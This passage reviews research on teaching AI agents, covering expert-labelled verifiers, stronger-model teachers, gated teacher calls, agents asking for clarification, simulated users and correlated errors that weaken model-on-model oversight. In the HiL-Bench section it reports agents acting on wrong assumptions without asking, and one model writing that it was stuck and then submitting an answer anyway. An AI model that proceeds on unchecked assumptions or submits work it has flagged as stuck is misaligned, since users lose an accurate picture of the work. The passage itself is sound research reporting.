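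*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) still relied on experts. Modern reasoning models write long solutions full of false starts, which are tiring to check. A language model first cuts each solution down to the steps that support its final answer. The current verifier then checks the short version several times. If five of eight checks place the first error at the same step, the solution's consistency score is 5/8. Experts review the least consistent cases, marking the first wrong step and explaining the mistake. They also check a small share of consistent cases, in case the verifier is overconfident.

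After several rounds, the experts had labelled more than 40,000 solutions. On a separate test set without reference answers, the final verifier gave the correct verdict on the first error 71.9% of the time, up from 61.7% for the model it started from. A much larger reward model trained on automatic labels scored 55.1%. This suggests that expert labels are still valuable for subtle errors, although the models also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their selection with an equal number of randomly chosen solutions, so the result doesn't show how much expert time the selection saved. The summaries may also be a weak point, because a summary that corrects a mistake without noting it would hide the mistake from the expert.

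### Stronger models as teachers

In Lauffer and colleagues' method, the learner starts work on a software bug, and a stronger model, the teacher, takes over at a random turn. The learner trains only on the teacher's part of attempts whose final code passes the tests. In one example, the learner spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the teacher found and fixed it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a small learner trained this way solved 14% more bugs than one trained to copy full demonstrations, and a larger learner solved 13% more.

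Those gains are relative. Some attempts passed the tests but included long stretches of rereading the same files, and training on them could severely harm the learner. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a related method that mixes the learner's and teacher's turns within an attempt. The method beat the strongest alternative training method by 3.9 percentage points with one small learner and 3.6 with another. These results show that a teacher's answers are useful in situations the learner reaches, but choosing the takeover point at random doesn't find the learner's hardest step.

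### Teaching web agents on a budget

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, studied when to call the teacher and which parts of its demonstration to use. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that operated web pages. The teacher was GPT-4o, a stronger model that charges for each use. Tasks arrived one at a time in a fixed order:

1. The learner attempts the task. If it succeeds, the next task begins.
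2. If it fails, a gate estimates whether the teacher could solve the task, and skips the call if that seems too unlikely.
3. Otherwise the teacher attempts the whole task from the beginning.
4. If the teacher succeeds, the system keeps a few turns from each attempt and trains the learner to favour the teacher's turns over its own.

#### The gate

The gates in earlier sections estimate whether the learner needs help. Here the learner has already failed, so the gate estimates whether help would work. It remembers how the teacher did on past failures and finds the ten whose names and goals most resemble the new task. The estimated chance that the teacher will succeed is

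$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher solved past task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_i$ is larger for more similar tasks. Suppose memory holds three similar tasks, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the teacher solved only the last. Then $\hat p$ is 0.13, and the system doesn't call the teacher, because the threshold was 0.35 on one benchmark and 0.30 on the other. If the teacher had also solved the second task, $\hat p$ would be 0.47 and the call would go ahead. When the weights add up to less than 0.5, the system calls the teacher anyway to gather evidence.

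The memory grows only when the teacher tries a task, so after a few unlucky failures the gate could keep rejecting similar tasks and never correct its estimate.

#### The turns it keeps

The system keeps the turns from the teacher's attempt that the learner would have been least likely to choose. It also keeps the turns from the learner's failed attempt that the learner was most likely to choose, since the learner will probably repeat them. It keeps up to three turns from each attempt on one benchmark and up to four on the other.

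In one task, the agent had to enter an item that starts with "Gua" and ends with "uam". The teacher typed "Gua", picked "Guam" from a menu, changed it to "Guaguam" and submitted it. The system dropped the submit turn, which the learner could already do, and kept the rest. The change to "Guaguam" received the highest score of all the teacher's turns, even though it was unnecessary because "Guam" already fits the instruction. A turn can be unlikely because it shows a skill the learner lacks or because it is odd, and this selection rule can't distinguish the two.

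#### What it saved

MiniWoB has short tasks such as filling in forms, and TimeWarp has longer ones. The table shows the number of tasks solved at the first attempt, averaged over repeated runs. DPO and SimPO both train a model to prefer one attempt to another. Compute is in units of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations.

| Benchmark and method | Tasks solved | Teacher calls | Learner's training compute |
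|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, 125 tasks: learner without teaching | 30 | – | – |
| Copying the teacher's successes | 29 | 95 | 6.2 |
| DPO on full attempts | 37.5 | 87 | 16.7 |
| DPO with gate and selected turns | 40.5 | 65 | 8.5 |
| SimPO on full attempts | 44.5 | 76.5 | 10.9 |
| SimPO with gate and selected turns | 40.5 | 63.5 | 5.9 |
| TimeWarp, 150 tasks: learner without teaching | 14 | – | – |
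| Copying the teacher's successes | 17 | 128 | 22.8 |
| DPO on full attempts | 41 | 105 | 60.3 |
| DPO with gate and selected turns | 39 | 76.5 | 20.4 |
| SimPO on full attempts | 50 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| SimPO with gate and selected turns | 46 | 77 | 19.9 |

Working alone, the teacher solved 84 and 73 of these tasks. The gate and turn selection together reduced teacher calls by 22.6% and the learner's compute by 52.1% on average, compared with training on full attempts. Zhang and colleagues call the success rates comparable, though with SimPO, the better training method, the learner solved four fewer tasks on each benchmark.

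The gate's contribution was modest. The researchers replayed 111 of the learner's failures on TimeWarp, 40 of which the teacher could solve. The gate found 35 of those 40 with 85 calls, while 85 random calls would have found about 31. The researchers didn't compare the gate with ones based on novelty or risk. The paper describes a problem with fixed limits on calls and training, but the method doesn't enforce those limits. It uses fewer calls because the gate rejects some potential calls.

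If the teacher were a person, selecting turns would save no teaching time, because the person would complete the whole task before any turns are selected. The gate would save time, but it avoids tasks the teacher seems unable to solve. When the teacher is a model, those 71 unsolved failures may be the ones most worth sending to a person, but the study didn't try this.

### Asking where help changes the outcome

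Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained an agent to decide when to call a stronger model during simulated household tasks described in text. On the harder of two kinds of task, asking whenever the predicted chance of success was low solved 42.5% of tasks with about one request each, compared with 47.5% for asking at random. The stronger model would take one step that improved the situation, then the agent would resume and soon get stuck, so control kept switching between them. SafeDAgger's very short interventions caused similar trouble on robots.

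The better rule takes into account what happens after the help. Min and colleagues recorded many attempts with help at random moments, and used them to estimate how each request changes the agent's later situations. Each request deducts a penalty $r$ from the reward. The agent asks only if

$$\Delta p > r\,\Delta M,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the increase in the chance of success and $\Delta M$ measures the increase in expected requests over the rest of the task. Changing $r$ produces policies for different budgets without collecting new data.

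With this rule, the agent solved 62.5% of tasks with an average of one request per task. It solved 30% without help and 67.5% with help at every step, or roughly eight times per task. The test had only 40 tasks, and the agent solved six more with this rule than with random requests, so the difference could be due to chance. The agent also didn't train on the help it received, so these results show how well it finishes tasks with help rather than whether it learns to do them alone.

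### Do agents ask people at the right points?

In 2026, researchers tested this mostly with software in place of the person. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and had people remove three to five essential facts from each or make them unclear. For example, the agent might be asked to count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. The agent could question a language model that had these facts and revealed each one only when asked about it. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of missing or unclear facts the agents asked about.

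| Agent | Database tasks solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Programming tasks solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

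A task fails if even one gap remains, so the product rule applies again. If the gaps are independent, an agent that asks about each one 61% of the time will ask about all four in 14% of attempts. Most gaps also became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong assumption without noticing a gap. Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

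#### How long an answer stays useful

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured when an answer helps most by giving agents missing facts at fixed points, whether or not they asked. On one set of short tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Information about which data to use seemed to lose its value more slowly, but supplying it at the halfway point raised success only from 33% to 36%, a difference of one case out of 28.

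In the paper's programming tasks, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% without it. This contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. A late answer can still be useful if the agent can revise its work.

The same study let three models ask questions whenever they chose, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of them asked at the best time. That seems right for questions about goals on the short tasks, but the free sessions used office tasks so difficult that timing had made no reliable difference to goal questions in the first experiment. Newer models may also ask differently.

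#### Training agents to ask

Training can improve the questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. It earned 0.3 points for a question about a real gap in the instructions, lost 0.1 for a pointless one, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. But on a task with four gaps, asking a question raises the expected total reward whenever the chance of revealing a new gap is above about 15%. Every task had gaps, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would avoid asking questions when the instructions were complete.

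Other methods more directly reward questions that get useful answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a fixed reference model to compare the probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. If the user replies that they meant 2019, and this raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the question earns $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. A question earns zero if the reply leaves the probability unchanged. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar principle to tool-using agents, which ask only when an answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes training that penalises answering too early, with a model acting as both user and judge.

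#### Simulated people and real ones

Simulated users make these tests easier than real use. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 models that played users in a customer-service benchmark. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, who gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than people did. Trinh and Gulati's simulated users always knew the missing fact and supplied it at once, but a real user may be in a meeting, misread the question or not have decided yet. So unhelpful users probably don't explain the low scores in these studies, and the gains from training may be smaller with real users.

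### What a model teacher saves, and what it may miss

A model can label thousands of solutions overnight without interrupting anyone. It loses this advantage if it makes the same mistakes as the learner, because it will then mark them as correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often make the same errors, especially models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In Duan and colleagues' main experiment, the learner, the labeller and the model that wrote the solutions all came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and warns that this could reduce what one model gains from training on another's answers.

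If the learner and teacher each err on 10% of steps and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of steps. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, that rises to about 3.3%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.25 when pairs of 15 openly available models judged the same claims. Reading the models' internal states instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

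Adding more judges may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with people's labels, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judge. The study couldn't separate the effect of similar training from that of disagreement among the human labellers. Either way, a system that consults a person only when its models disagree would miss the errors they share.

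An independent check reduces the danger. Software tests can reject a bad repair even if both learner and teacher think it is right, and comparing solutions with a known final answer exposes many wrong ones. Both kinds of check have limits. Wu and colleagues estimated that 7% of the solutions in one dataset had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. They also asked experts to check some steps on which the models agreed, which can find errors that tests and known answers miss.

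A stronger model also can't supply a fact that only the user knows, such as how many seconds the user had in mind for a quick pit stop, though it may be able to find the wrong line in a proof.
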